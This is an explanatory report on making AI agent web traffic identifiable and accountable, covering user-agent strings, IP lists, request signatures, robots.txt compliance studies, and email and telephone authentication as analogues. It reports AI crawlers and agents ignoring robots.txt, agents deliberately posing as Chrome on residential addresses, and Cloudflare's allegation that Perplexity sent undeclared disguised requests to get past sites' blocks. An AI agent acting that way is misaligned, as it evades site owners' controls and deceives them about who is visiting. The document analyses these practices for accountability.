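# Making AI agent traffic identifiable and accountable online: arrangements among developers, websites, security vendors and governments

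## What a website can and cannot tell about an AI agent

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal for a user by taking actions. On the web, agents open pages, compare prices, fill in forms and sometimes make payments. The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent software. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service and sends its traffic. Often one company is both.

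Websites have had automated visitors for as long as there have been search engines, whose crawlers copy pages to index them. A crawler collects pages for the company that runs it, while an agent does tasks for one person, often inside that person's account and on pages designed for people. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a post from Cloudflare, which sells traffic filtering to websites, "Block it and you block your customer." But a site that admits every agent also admits software run by fraudsters. To choose among agents, a site needs identification, a way to establish which software, operator or user a request comes from. Accountability, the ability to make someone answer for what an agent did, also depends on identification, because a site cannot bill, sue or ban a party it cannot identify.

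### One booking, two agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to Oslo for under 300 euros. If the agent is hosted, it runs on its operator's servers, typically in a browser inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre). The browser sends the airline's site a web request, a message asking for a page.

The request arrives from an IP address, the number the network uses to deliver the reply. A client can't make up an address, because the reply wouldn't reach it, but it can use another machine's address by routing its traffic through that machine. The airline can look up which network the address belongs to, and for a hosted agent this is usually a data centre. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome, a security vendor (a company that filters traffic for many sites), traced 99.3% of sampled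 requests from Muse, Meta's personal agent, to cloud and content-delivery networks. Such an address suggests that the request is automated, but it identifies the operator only if the operator has published a list of the addresses it uses, because thousands of companies rent servers from the same clouds.

The request also contains a user-agent string, a line of text in which the client names itself. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) gives the string for Anthropic's hosted agent, which looks like Chrome's on a Linux computer but has "Claude-Agent/1.0" in the middle. Anyone can copy such a string. In early 2026 DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-externalagent, and 7.9 million that falsely used that of ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT users, according to TechIntelPro's *DataDome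 report finds most organizations flying blind as agentic traffic surges* (2026). A site can catch a copied name by comparing the request's IP address with the operator's list of addresses. Search Engine Journal found official lists for the crawlers and agents of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon, but could verify none for Meta's crawlers.

Once the pages load, the airline can also record which pages the visitor opens, how fast it types and whether it scrolls. Muse's daily traffic pattern looked more like people using a service than a scheduled crawl, and 8.9% of its sampled requests went to sensitive pages such as logins, carts and forms. At checkout, the airline learns a passenger's name and a card number.

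If the same user gives the task to a local agent, such as a Chrome extension on a home laptop, the request comes from a household internet provider's IP address. The user-agent string accurately identifies the browser as Chrome. If the user logged in last week, the browser also sends the stored login, so the airline sees a returning customer. Only the agent's behaviour might reveal it, and that is weak evidence. User-agent strings don't help distinguish automated from human traffic in general either. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) found that 78.6% of automated traffic on Cloudflare's network presented itself as Chrome in June 2026, compared with 68.3% of human traffic.

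The hosted agent is therefore easier for the airline to recognise as a machine, and the local agent is easier to connect to a person. A site that tightens its rules against data-centre traffic will mostly block hosted agents, including those whose operators identify them properly, and leave local ones unaffected.

### Four separate questions

"Who is this visitor?" bundles together several things that a site may want to know:

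1. Is the visitor automated?
2. Which operator runs it?
3. Which user does it serve?
4. What did that user authorise?

Knowing whether a visitor is automated seldom tells a website who operates it or which user it acts for. A data-centre IP address suggests automation but doesn't identify the operator. An operator's published list of IP addresses can confirm that the traffic is its own, but not which of its users, who may number in the millions, sent the agent. A login identifies an account, but the account holder may be typing in person, may have sent an agent, or may have had the password stolen.

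An agent's authorisation is the hardest thing for a website to observe. Suppose a user sets a limit of 300 euros for a plane ticket and the agent buys one for 420. The airline has a valid card, a logged-in customer and a completed form, but it cannot see the limit in the traffic. It has no record of the delegation, which is the user's grant of authority to the agent to act within stated limits. Without that record, the airline cannot tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind, and it has little evidence to offer if the customer disputes the charge.

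A public-key signature is much firmer evidence of an operator's identity than a name or an address. The operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes at a web address. Before sending a request, the software computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and chosen parts of the request, and attaches it. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check succeeds only if the private key produced that signature and nobody has altered the signed parts since. Deriving the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computation, so an impostor who has read many signed requests still cannot sign a new one. A valid signature therefore links the request to whoever holds the private key. It does not show what the user instructed the agent to do, and an agent that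 scrapes the site or commits fraud can also have a valid signature.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic count, selects 30 products from 95 candidates. Each had to act with little supervision, work off the shelf for general tasks and have some reach, measured by search interest or by the size or standing of its developer. The index covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. It records 45 fields for each product, drawn from public documents with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and four of them sent substantive comments.

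Seven of the 30 agents published both stable user-agent strings and the IP ranges that a site needs to verify them. Six openly used Chrome-like strings and residential or local addresses so that their traffic blended in with human traffic. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

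Staufer and colleagues examined what developers had documented and did not measure traffic, so an agent may identify itself to sites even if its developer has not documented it. The figure of 21 also covers disclosure to the agent's own users, which matters little to an airline. Many of the enterprise platforms do much of their work through connectors to business software and rarely visit outside websites. The counts for published addresses and for signatures are the ones relevant to the flight booking, and they are low even after allowing for these limitations.

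Meta launched Muse in September 2026, and by October it produced 59% of the agent requests that the security vendor HUMAN Security observed, with ChatGPT Agent next at 15.9%, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Muse also signs requests, but not consistently. On 10 November, half of its requests on DataDome's network carried no signature. Meta had just moved Muse's public keys from a meta.com address to a muse.ai one, so any site that accepted only the old address treated even the signed requests as unverified. Meta has told users that Muse's browsing "will appear as your activity" to the sites it visits.

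Signing looks far more common when measured by requests than by products, where the figure is one in thirty. But the request figure overstates how common signing is, because HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises. It leaves out any browser extension whose activity it mistakes for the user's own.

### How much traffic is automated

Published figures for the automated share of web traffic differ mainly because they count different things. Imperva, a security vendor owned by the French group Thales, put the share at 51% for 2024, and its *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts it at 53% for 2025. TechnologyChecker points out that Imperva measures the applications it defends, where hostile automation is concentrated. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted a figure of 57.4% in June 2026. That figure counts only requests for web pages, as Observer's *Matthew Prince Wants Cloudflare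 to Gatekeep the Agentic Web* (2026) notes. The newest figure, from the analytics firm Statcounter, is much lower and appears in Report's *Azərbaycandakı internet trafikində botların payı noyabrda 60 % artıb* (2026).

| Automated share | Period | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2024 | Traffic to applications that Imperva defends | Imperva |
| 53% | 2025 | The same | Imperva |
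| 57.4% | June 2026 | Requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network | Observer |
| 35.5% | July to September 2026 | All web requests on Cloudflare's network | TechnologyChecker |
| 28.1% | November 2026 | Statcounter's estimate of global traffic | Report |

The two Cloudflare rows are compatible because one counts all requests and the other counts only page requests. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests its images, scripts and style sheets, often dozens of files, whereas many crawlers request only the page. People therefore account for most requests overall but fewer than half of page requests. In the first quarter of 2026, automation accounted for 30.5% of all requests and more than 50% of page requests (Weiss, *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, 2026). Cloudflare's publicity can blur the difference. *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automation at more than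 half of "traffic" without specifying which kind, and was published at the end of a quarter in which automation accounted for 35.5% of all requests.

People made 43.5% of page requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare's review of that year, cited in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic*. Reports that machines overtook people in June 2026 therefore also need correcting.

These shares all depend on estimates of which requests come from humans. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* explains that the company scores requests and treats those from 1 to 29 as likely automated and those from 30 to 99 as likely human, so a local agent that scores 30 is counted as human. A change in the scoring can also look like a change in traffic. On 24 September 2026, the automated share jumped by about two points overnight, and it rose the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, which TechnologyChecker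 interprets as a probable reclassification.

Agents account for a small share of automated traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) reports that HUMAN Security attributed roughly 50% of the traffic it observed to machines of all kinds and about 2% to agents. Agent traffic is growing very fast from that small base. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites HUMAN figures showing a 7,851% rise in one year in traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms. HUMAN's October 2026 count of agent requests was about eight times its August count. Agents still mostly browse. In October, 85% of their requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% to checkout and payment pages.

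### Who holds the missing facts

Others can see most of what the airline cannot. The operator of a hosted agent has the user's account and logs of what the user asked and what the agent did. It can suspend the user or change the agent's behaviour. It has little reason to give the logs to every site that asks, and its users have reasons to object if it does. On enterprise platforms, this knowledge is divided further. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform nor the business that configures an agent can fully inspect the other's contribution.

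A website has the best view of what an agent does on its own pages. As Galilee and colleagues note, it often also knows the person using the agent, from a login or past purchases. It can also refuse service. But it cannot see what the agent does on other sites, so an agent that tries the same stolen card at forty airlines may look to each airline like a customer whose payment failed.

A security vendor can see requests to many websites. More than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, and the company trains its detection on billions of requests a day. One decision by such a vendor can open or close a large part of the web to an agent's operator, even though the vendor has never seen the user's instructions. Many sites lack this protection, however. TechnologyChecker found a bot-defence product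 on about 19% of the 29.9 million business domains it crawls, most often Google's reCAPTCHA test.

Payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard connect the buyer's bank with the merchant's, and their rules decide who bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a purchase. This gives them influence over both merchants and operators, but they have yet to settle how the rules apply to agents. Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Osmonbekov that agents cannot fully take part in the online economy until payments and liability are resolved.

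Browser makers matter most for local agents. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide what an extension may do and what a browser reveals to a site, so they could make browsers mark the clicks that come from software, or decide that sites should not get that information.

Governments can require operators to identify their agents, keep records and produce those records in court, whereas the other parties can only negotiate for these things. But governments can enforce such requirements only on operators they can find and have jurisdiction over, and the airline can't use an order for an operator's logs until it knows which operator to name.

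## Robots.txt and the identification of web crawlers

Crawlers were naming themselves to websites long before AI agents existed. The convention they followed dates from 1994. On 1 February that year, a faulty crawler called Websnarf crashed the server of Martijn Koster, an early web developer, according to *Obituary*, a commentary by Fries for the German technology site heise online. Koster responded by proposing that each site publish a text file, robots.txt, listing the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Operators adopted the idea voluntarily. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309.

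A rule aimed at one crawler needs a name to attach to, so robots.txt gave operators a reason to choose a name for each crawler, announce it and put it in the user-agent string. Nobody issues or registers these names. The airline from the Oslo booking might publish this file:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /checkout/

User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /checkout/
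Disallow: /search/
```

A crawler that follows the convention requests this file first and looks for its own name. Googlebot, named in the first group, may fetch everything except the checkout pages. That includes the search pages, because the last group applies only to crawlers that no other group names. ChatGPT-User and GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, may fetch nothing. If a site has no such file, crawlers may fetch anything. The airline's server does not enforce these rules, and would send GPTBot the checkout page if GPTBot requested it.

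### Checking a claimed Googlebot

Scrapers have good reason to call themselves Googlebot, since few sites block Google. Google therefore gives site owners a way to check the name against the IP address. Suppose the airline receives a request from 66.249.66.1 that identifies itself as Googlebot.

1. The airline's server asks the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, which name belongs to 66.249.66.1. This is a reverse lookup, and the answer is crawl-66-249-66-1.googlebot.com.
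2. The server checks that the name ends in a domain that Google uses for its crawlers, such as googlebot.com.
3. The server looks up that name in the ordinary direction. The answer is 66.249.66.1, which matches, so the request came from Google.

The third step is necessary because whoever controls a block of addresses also decides which names a reverse lookup returns for them. A scraper can make the reverse lookup of its own address return a googlebot.com name. But only Google can publish addresses under googlebot.com, so looking up that name will not return the scraper's address.

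Two lookups take time, so a busy site may prefer to compare the address with the IP ranges that Google publishes. Both methods work only if the crawler's operator has published the necessary records, and many AI companies were slow to do so. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) listed 21 AI crawlers and found published addresses for nine. The other twelve included Anthropic's ClaudeBot, for which the company has since published a list, and PerplexityBot, from the AI search company Perplexity.

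### Pages in return for visitors

Compliance with robots.txt was voluntary, but a search engine that ignored the file risked having its IP addresses blocked, which would leave pages missing from its index. Sites let search engines copy their pages because search results brought visitors who saw advertisements and bought things. A site that blocked a search engine disappeared from its results, so it lost those visitors.

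Cloudflare measures this exchange with a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers request for each visit its services send to a site. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) collects the monthly figures:

| Operator | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
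| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Mistral | 22 | 29,943 | No referrals counted |

Part of the gap exists because crawlers that collect training data send nobody back to the sites they crawl, and training accounted for 43.8% of AI-bot requests in October. The ratios can also change quickly. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* put Anthropic at 286,000 crawls per referral in January 2025 and 38,000 that July. The later fall to 484 came as Claude began sending people to the pages it cites. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals.

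The figures are less precise than they appear. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Anthropic said it could not confirm Cloudflare's numbers. Cloudflare counts a visit only if the browser passes on a header naming the page the visitor came from, and ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing that header in early October. On SEOmator's own site, visits from ChatGPT rose 48% from September to October while visits with the header fell almost to zero, so OpenAI's figure of 782 is too high. Chowdhury (2026) adds in *terms.txt* that visits from phone apps often lack the header, and that Cloudflare sells the remedy for the imbalance it measures. But even OpenAI's July figure, from before the links changed, is 67 times Google's.

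Google may also be sending websites fewer visitors in return for crawling them. Chowdhury cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't, though Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

Publishers responded by adding the names of AI crawlers to their robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026) compared archived copies of these files in *Is Misinformation More Open?* and found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Other sites bar AI crawlers less often. In October 2026, 14.6% of the 4,367 robots.txt files that Cloudflare scanned from top domains barred GPTBot from at least some pages, and 8% barred ChatGPT-User.

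### Do AI crawlers obey?

Liu and colleagues set up two websites, one with a robots.txt file that barred all crawlers and one with a file that barred AI crawlers by name. Between September 2024 and March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited without prompting from the researchers. Seven complied with the files, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Amazonbot. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched robots.txt but crawled anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching the file, and the visit puzzled the researchers because they had not asked ChatGPT for anything.

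Liu and colleagues also tested assistants, which fetch a page when a user asks for it. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt, but most third-party ones did not. The researchers asked thousands of apps in ChatGPT's store to open a test page and found 23 separate fetchers run by outside companies. Twenty never requested robots.txt, one usually skipped it, one requested it incorrectly because of a bug, and one obeyed it. Compliance was therefore good among well-known companies that crawl for themselves and poor among the small operators behind the apps, which few site owners could have named in a robots.txt file.

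Cui, Zha and colleagues, in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, got a different result for ChatGPT from Liu and colleagues. They collected 582,281 robots.txt files, about 7% of which named at least one of the 18 AI-related bots they tracked. They also ran a test on their own server, where robots.txt barred ChatGPT-User from one directory only. On 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page in that directory. The server log shows that ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the barred page. OpenAI had promised in its documentation at the time that ChatGPT-User would follow such rules. Liu and colleagues had tested complete bans, in November 2024, so OpenAI's software may have handled a ban on a single directory badly, or OpenAI may have changed the software between the two tests. One logged visit is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

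Cui and colleagues also looked for signs that companies had trained models on pages from sites that barred their crawlers. They gave each model a sentence from an article and asked it for the next one. Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original wording for 112 of 1,796 sentences. This is weak evidence that companies ignored robots.txt, because the sentences date from before May 2023 and OpenAI announced GPTBot only that August. A company could have copied the pages before the site had a crawler name to bar. The researchers point out that developers also get text through licences and data brokers.

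Server logs from ordinary websites give a broader but less certain view. Researchers at an American university tracked 130 self-declared bots in its logs for 40 days. According to Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues' summary, AI bots complied moderately well with robots.txt, and some apparent violations came from impostors using their names. Logs that identify bots only by name can therefore attribute violations to operators that didn't commit them.

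### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling in disguise. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and given them robots.txt files that barred all crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity about these sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers about their content. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read the robots.txt file and stopped crawling. Cloudflare also examined the traffic of customers who had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. It reported further requests that were labeled as Chrome on a Mac and came from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges, on networks that kept changing. It estimated this traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User.

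Perplexity replied that fetching a page because a user has asked about it is not crawling. It said that crawlers collect pages in advance to build a database, whereas its assistant opened a page to answer one question and did not keep it for training. The company also disputed Cloudflare's measurements, saying that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to Perplexity traffic from Browserbase, which rents out automated browsers to many customers. Perplexity said it used Browserbase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day.

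Cloudflare's evidence from the test domains is stronger than its estimate of millions of requests. Hardly anyone outside Cloudflare could have known that the test sites existed, so Perplexity's answers about them suggest that software working for Perplexity had read them. For the estimate, Cloudflare had to attribute requests with no name and no known address by their technical resemblance to other traffic, and requests from other Browserbase customers could look much the same.

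Perplexity's argument about user requests also addresses only the accusation that it ignored robots.txt, not the accusation that it sent undeclared requests. Cui and colleagues note that the company's documentation already stated that Perplexity-User does not follow robots.txt. Sites that disliked this policy could block Perplexity-User by name or address. They would lose that option if requests were undeclared, whether or not a user had asked for the page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots, a penalty that only a company filtering traffic for many sites could impose.

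### Is a user's agent a crawler?

RFC 9309 is written for crawlers, and Liu and colleagues observe that it does not clearly cover fetches that a user triggers. Each operator has decided for itself whether to follow robots.txt for these fetches. In the documentation that the 2025 studies examined, OpenAI promised to do so, while Meta and Perplexity did not.

The case for exempting AI agents from robots.txt starts from the user's rights. A customer may open an airline's checkout page in a browser such as Chrome, which loads the page without checking robots.txt. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, argue that an agent should have the same access as the person it acts for, and that sites should limit the rate of its requests instead of refusing them. Many existing rules also make little sense for agents. An airline may keep crawlers out of its checkout because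 a search engine has nothing to index there, but an agent that followed the same rule could not buy the ticket a customer had asked for.

Site owners can object that the exemption is easy to abuse and ignores the value of a human visit, since an assistant that reads an article and reports the answer may leave the publisher with no reader and no advertising income. The site also has to trust the operator with later use of the page. Liu and colleagues warn that pages fetched for a user could end up in training data if the operator trains on its conversation logs. A request also looks the same to the server whether a person asked for that page or a company is copying the whole site one page at a time.

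Much of the disagreement comes from treating all user requests alike. Chowdhury separates agents that fetch pages for a service, such as an answer engine, from agents that a specific person has authorised, which could use that person's subscription. An answer engine that reads thousands of articles a minute competes with the sites it reads, as a crawler's operator may, whereas an agent that buys a ticket brings the airline a sale. Robots.txt can express this difference only if operators use a separate name for each activity, and in practice it cannot single out a local agent that appears as Chrome. Amazon has since sued Perplexity in a related dispute about shopping agents.

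### Blocking by default and new standards

Many sites had already stopped relying on robots.txt before the Perplexity dispute. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024, first as an ordinary Chrome browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% blocked the crawlers but not the browser. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt.

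Cloudflare made it much easier for sites to block AI crawlers by adding a one-click option, which The Decoder dates to July 2024. Few sites used it at first; Liu and colleagues found it switched on at 107 of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine. In July 2025 Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default unless the site owner allowed them. This matters more than the one-click option because many owners never change a default.

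Cloudflare divided the traffic further in July 2026, when Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* announced separate controls for search, training and agents. The agent group includes ChatGPT-User and browsers driven by Claude or Gemini. From 15 September, new domains would by default block training crawlers and agents on pages with advertisements, and admit search crawlers on all pages. Cloudflare reasons that an advertisement shows the owner wants a person to see the page. Its defaults thus place agents acting for users in a separate category from crawlers, but do not treat them as equivalent to the users.

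Google's crawler is harder to classify, because Google uses the pages it collects for both search and AI. Blocking Googlebot would remove a site from Google's search results, and Google supplied 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted in October 2026. Sites can opt out of AI training by barring "Google-Extended", a name Google looks for when it reads robots.txt. No crawler sends requests under that name, so sites can opt out this way only through robots.txt, which is voluntary, and not by blocking requests at the server. Lee and Becker want Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. They announced that, from 15 September, a site's block on training would also stop Googlebot unless the owner opted out.

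Drafts from the IETF's AI Preferences working group define separate preferences for uses such as AI training and search, which a site could state in robots.txt or in the headers it sends with each page. A publisher could then allow indexing and refuse training without listing every company's crawler. The group's charter excludes enforcement and authentication, so a site would still depend on crawler operators to follow its preferences and would need another way to identify them.

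In 2025, Gary Illyes of Google and colleagues proposed a separate IETF draft on best practices for crawler operators. Under the draft, operators should obey robots.txt, name their crawlers clearly and publish their IP ranges in a common format, along with a page explaining how they use the content they collect and how to block their crawlers. Sites could then check any cooperating crawler by its address, much as they check Googlebot. Address checks would help less with hosted agents, because when an operator runs crawlers and agents from the same addresses, the site still has to trust the operator to say which is which.

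## Email and telephone calls: proving who sent a message or placed a call

Email and the telephone both ran for decades without any way to check where a message or call came from. Under the 1982 email protocol, a sending server can put any sender's address on a message, and telephone companies traditionally passed on whatever caller ID they received. One of the oldest ways to check an email's origin is a published list of IP addresses, which websites also use to check Googlebot. Both networks now use cryptographic signatures. Large mailbox providers pushed senders to authenticate their email by refusing mail that lacked authentication, and the US Congress ordered telephone companies to sign calls.

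### Checking one forged email

Suppose a fraudster wants a customer of the airline from the Oslo booking to pay for the ticket a second time. The fraudster owns the domain cheap-seats.example and sends this message:

```
Envelope sender:  bounce@cheap-seats.example
From:             bookings@airline.example
Subject:          Your payment failed
```

An email has two sender addresses. The sending server provides the envelope address when it delivers the message, and error notices go to that address. The recipient normally sees only the From address. The two often differ for legitimate reasons, such as when a company hires a mailing service, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that a message is forged.

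The airline can protect its name by publishing three records in the DNS:

```
airline.example
    v=spf1 ip4:192.0.2.0/24 -all
key1._domainkey.airline.example
    v=DKIM1; k=rsa; p=(the airline's public key)
_dmarc.airline.example
    v=DMARC1; p=reject; rua=mailto:reports@airline.example
```

When the forged message arrives, the customer's mailbox provider checks it in four steps.

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** The provider looks up the domain in the envelope address and compares the sending server's IP address with the list that the domain's owner has published. The envelope address is at cheap-seats.example, where the fraudster has listed the server, so the message passes. The provider never consults the airline's list.
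2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The provider looks for a signature covering the body and chosen header lines. The signature names a domain, and the provider fetches that domain's public key from the DNS. The fraudster doesn't have the airline's private key but can sign as cheap-seats.example, so the message passes again.
3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance).** The provider compares the From address with the domains that passed. Only cheap-seats.example passed, and the From address is at airline.example, so the message fails.
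4. **The owner's policy.** The provider reads the airline's DMARC record. The setting "p=reject" asks it to refuse the message. With "quarantine" the airline would ask for delivery to the spam folder, and with "none" it would ask for no special treatment.

A DKIM signature works on the same principle as the signed web requests that some agents now send. SPF and DKIM each authenticate a domain that the recipient may never see, and only DMARC checks whether that domain matches the one in the From address the recipient sees.

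The airline's messages pass DMARC if either SPF or DKIM passes with a matching domain. Requiring both would block too much legitimate mail. If a customer's old university address forwards the airline's message, the message arrives from the university's IP address, which the airline has not listed, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature survives forwarding unless the forwarder changes the message, as mailing lists do when they add a footer. In 2014 Yahoo asked other providers to reject mail that used its domain but failed DMARC, and messages that Yahoo users posted to mailing lists began to bounce.

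Receivers may depart from the domain owner's policy for such reasons. The IETF's *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* describes the policy as a preference that receivers can consider when deciding how to handle a message.

DMARC was in wide use long before it was a formal standard. It first appeared in the IETF's document series in 2015 as an informational document, outside the standards process, as EmailKarma's *Preparing your DMARC records for DMARCbis* recounts. The IETF moved it to the standards track on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026), with RFC 9989 for the core protocol and two further documents for reports. The revision changed how a receiver decides whether two names, such as mail.airline.example and airline.example, belong to the same owner. Receivers used to consult a separately maintained list of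 public suffixes such as "co.uk", but now they query the DNS for DMARC records at successively shorter names.

### Reports back to the sender

Receivers send aggregate reports to the "rua" address in the airline's record. These reports, usually daily, list the IP addresses that sent mail under the airline's name, how many messages came from each, and whether they passed. The airline needs the reports because it may not know all its senders. Its loyalty scheme might use one mailing service and its recruitment office another. A careful domain owner therefore starts with the policy "none", uses the reports to find and fix legitimate senders that fail, and only then asks receivers to reject mail that fails. DMARC also provides for failure reports on individual messages, but many receivers don't send them because they can expose private correspondence.

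Neither kind of report shows whether people wanted the mail. Mailbox providers learn that a message was unwanted when a user clicks "report spam". Many forward the complaint to the sender or mailing service if it has registered to receive complaints about its own messages, an arrangement called a feedback loop. The mailing service can then remove the recipient from a list or close the account of a customer who is sending spam. Google instead shows senders which campaigns drew complaints.

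Much of this cooperation developed through the Messaging, Malware and Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), which dates from 2004. Mailbox providers, mailing services and security vendors use it to share information about abuse and agree on operating practices. In 2011, the IETF published the group's recommendations for running feedback loops as RFC 6449. M3AAWG can't compel a sender to follow its advice, but some of its members can refuse the sender's mail.

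### Google and Yahoo set conditions for delivery

Google and Yahoo used that power in February 2024, when both began to require authentication from bulk senders. Google's threshold is 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google's *Email sender guidelines* also set some requirements for everyone else:

| Requirement | All senders | Bulk senders |
|---|---|---|
| SPF and DKIM | Either | Both |
| DMARC record | Not required | Required, though the policy may be "none" |
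| From address matches a domain that passed | Not required | Required for direct mail |
| Encrypted connection between servers | Required | Required |
| One-click unsubscribe | Not required | Required for marketing and subscribed messages |
| Spam complaints | Below 0.30% | Below 0.30% |

A sender can exceed the complaint limit even if all its mail is authenticated, because the limit concerns conduct. Google calculates the complaint rate daily and advises senders to stay below 0.1%. A company that sends 5,000 messages to Gmail users in a day would reach 0.30% with 15 complaints.

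Google enforced the rules gradually. It first delayed some non-compliant mail and returned error codes for the specific fault, such as a missing DMARC policy, so senders could correct it and try again. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* announced stricter enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejections. Twilio's *Complete guide to sending email to Google* reproduces one rejection notice, issued when the From address doesn't match an authenticated domain. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025, according to the compliance checklist *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*.

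Google has reported that Gmail users received 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 65%. That is a large effect for a rule that no government imposed, and it came two years before DMARC reached the standards track. But a spammer who set up SPF and DKIM to satisfy Google would have contributed to the drop, so the figure does not measure spam.

### Why spammers also pass

The fraudster in the example can pass DMARC by using their own domain, which costs a few dollars a year, instead of forging the airline's. If the fraudster registers airline-refunds.example, publishes all three records for it and writes from bookings@airline-refunds.example, the message passes every check because it does come from the domain in the From address. A criminal who breaks into an airline employee's mailbox can send authenticated mail from airline.example itself.

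Mailbox providers judge a sender's reputation separately from authentication, using complaints and the past behaviour of its domain and IP addresses. Google built its tools for senders with one dashboard for the share of mail that passes authentication and others for reputation. All of a sender's mail can pass authentication and still go to the spam folder.

Authentication makes judgements about a domain's reputation more reliable. Without it, anyone could send email as airline.example, so a provider that counted complaints against that name would punish the airline for other people's forgeries, and a provider that trusted the name would help the forgers. A spammer can still abandon a domain once its reputation is bad and register another. Providers respond by treating unfamiliar domains with suspicion, so honest new businesses usually have to start with small mailings and build up over several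 weeks.

### Signing a telephone call

US law prohibited fraudulent caller ID well before telephone companies could detect it. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* explains that the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009 bans misleading caller ID sent with intent to defraud or cause harm. Some callers have honest reasons to show a different number. A company, for example, may want its main number to appear on calls from any of its lines. A useful check therefore has to establish whether the caller has a right to use the number shown.

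The American system for proving who placed a call is STIR/SHAKEN. An IETF working group wrote the STIR protocols for signing caller ID. ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, and the SIP Forum wrote SHAKEN, which specifies how to use those protocols across the industry. The system works on networks that carry calls over the Internet Protocol (IP) and set them up using a protocol called SIP. Suppose the airline phones a passenger about a cancelled flight.

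1. The airline's telephone system passes the call to its provider, with the airline's main number as the caller ID.
2. The provider considers what it knows about this customer and its right to the number, and chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.
3. The provider creates a token, called a PASSporT, containing the calling and called numbers, the time and the attestation level. It signs the token with its private key and adds it to the message that sets up the call, with a link to the certificate that holds its public key.
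4. Any intermediate providers pass the token along with the call.
5. The passenger's provider fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and verifies the signature. It can then use the result, together with other data, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or show a spam warning.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, gives the criteria for each level:

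| Level | What the signing provider asserts |
|---|---|
| A, full | It put the call onto the IP network, can identify its customer, and has verified the customer's association with the number |
| B, partial | It put the call onto the IP network and can identify its customer, but has not verified the association with the number |
| C, gateway | It has no relationship with the caller, as when it brings in a call from abroad, or it cannot meet the criteria for A or B |

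The signature identifies the provider, and the attestation level is that provider's opinion of its customer. If a fraudster uses the airline's number to call through a different provider, that provider should choose B or C because it has no evidence that the number belongs to the fraudster. However, the cryptography doesn't prevent it from choosing A.

### Who may sign

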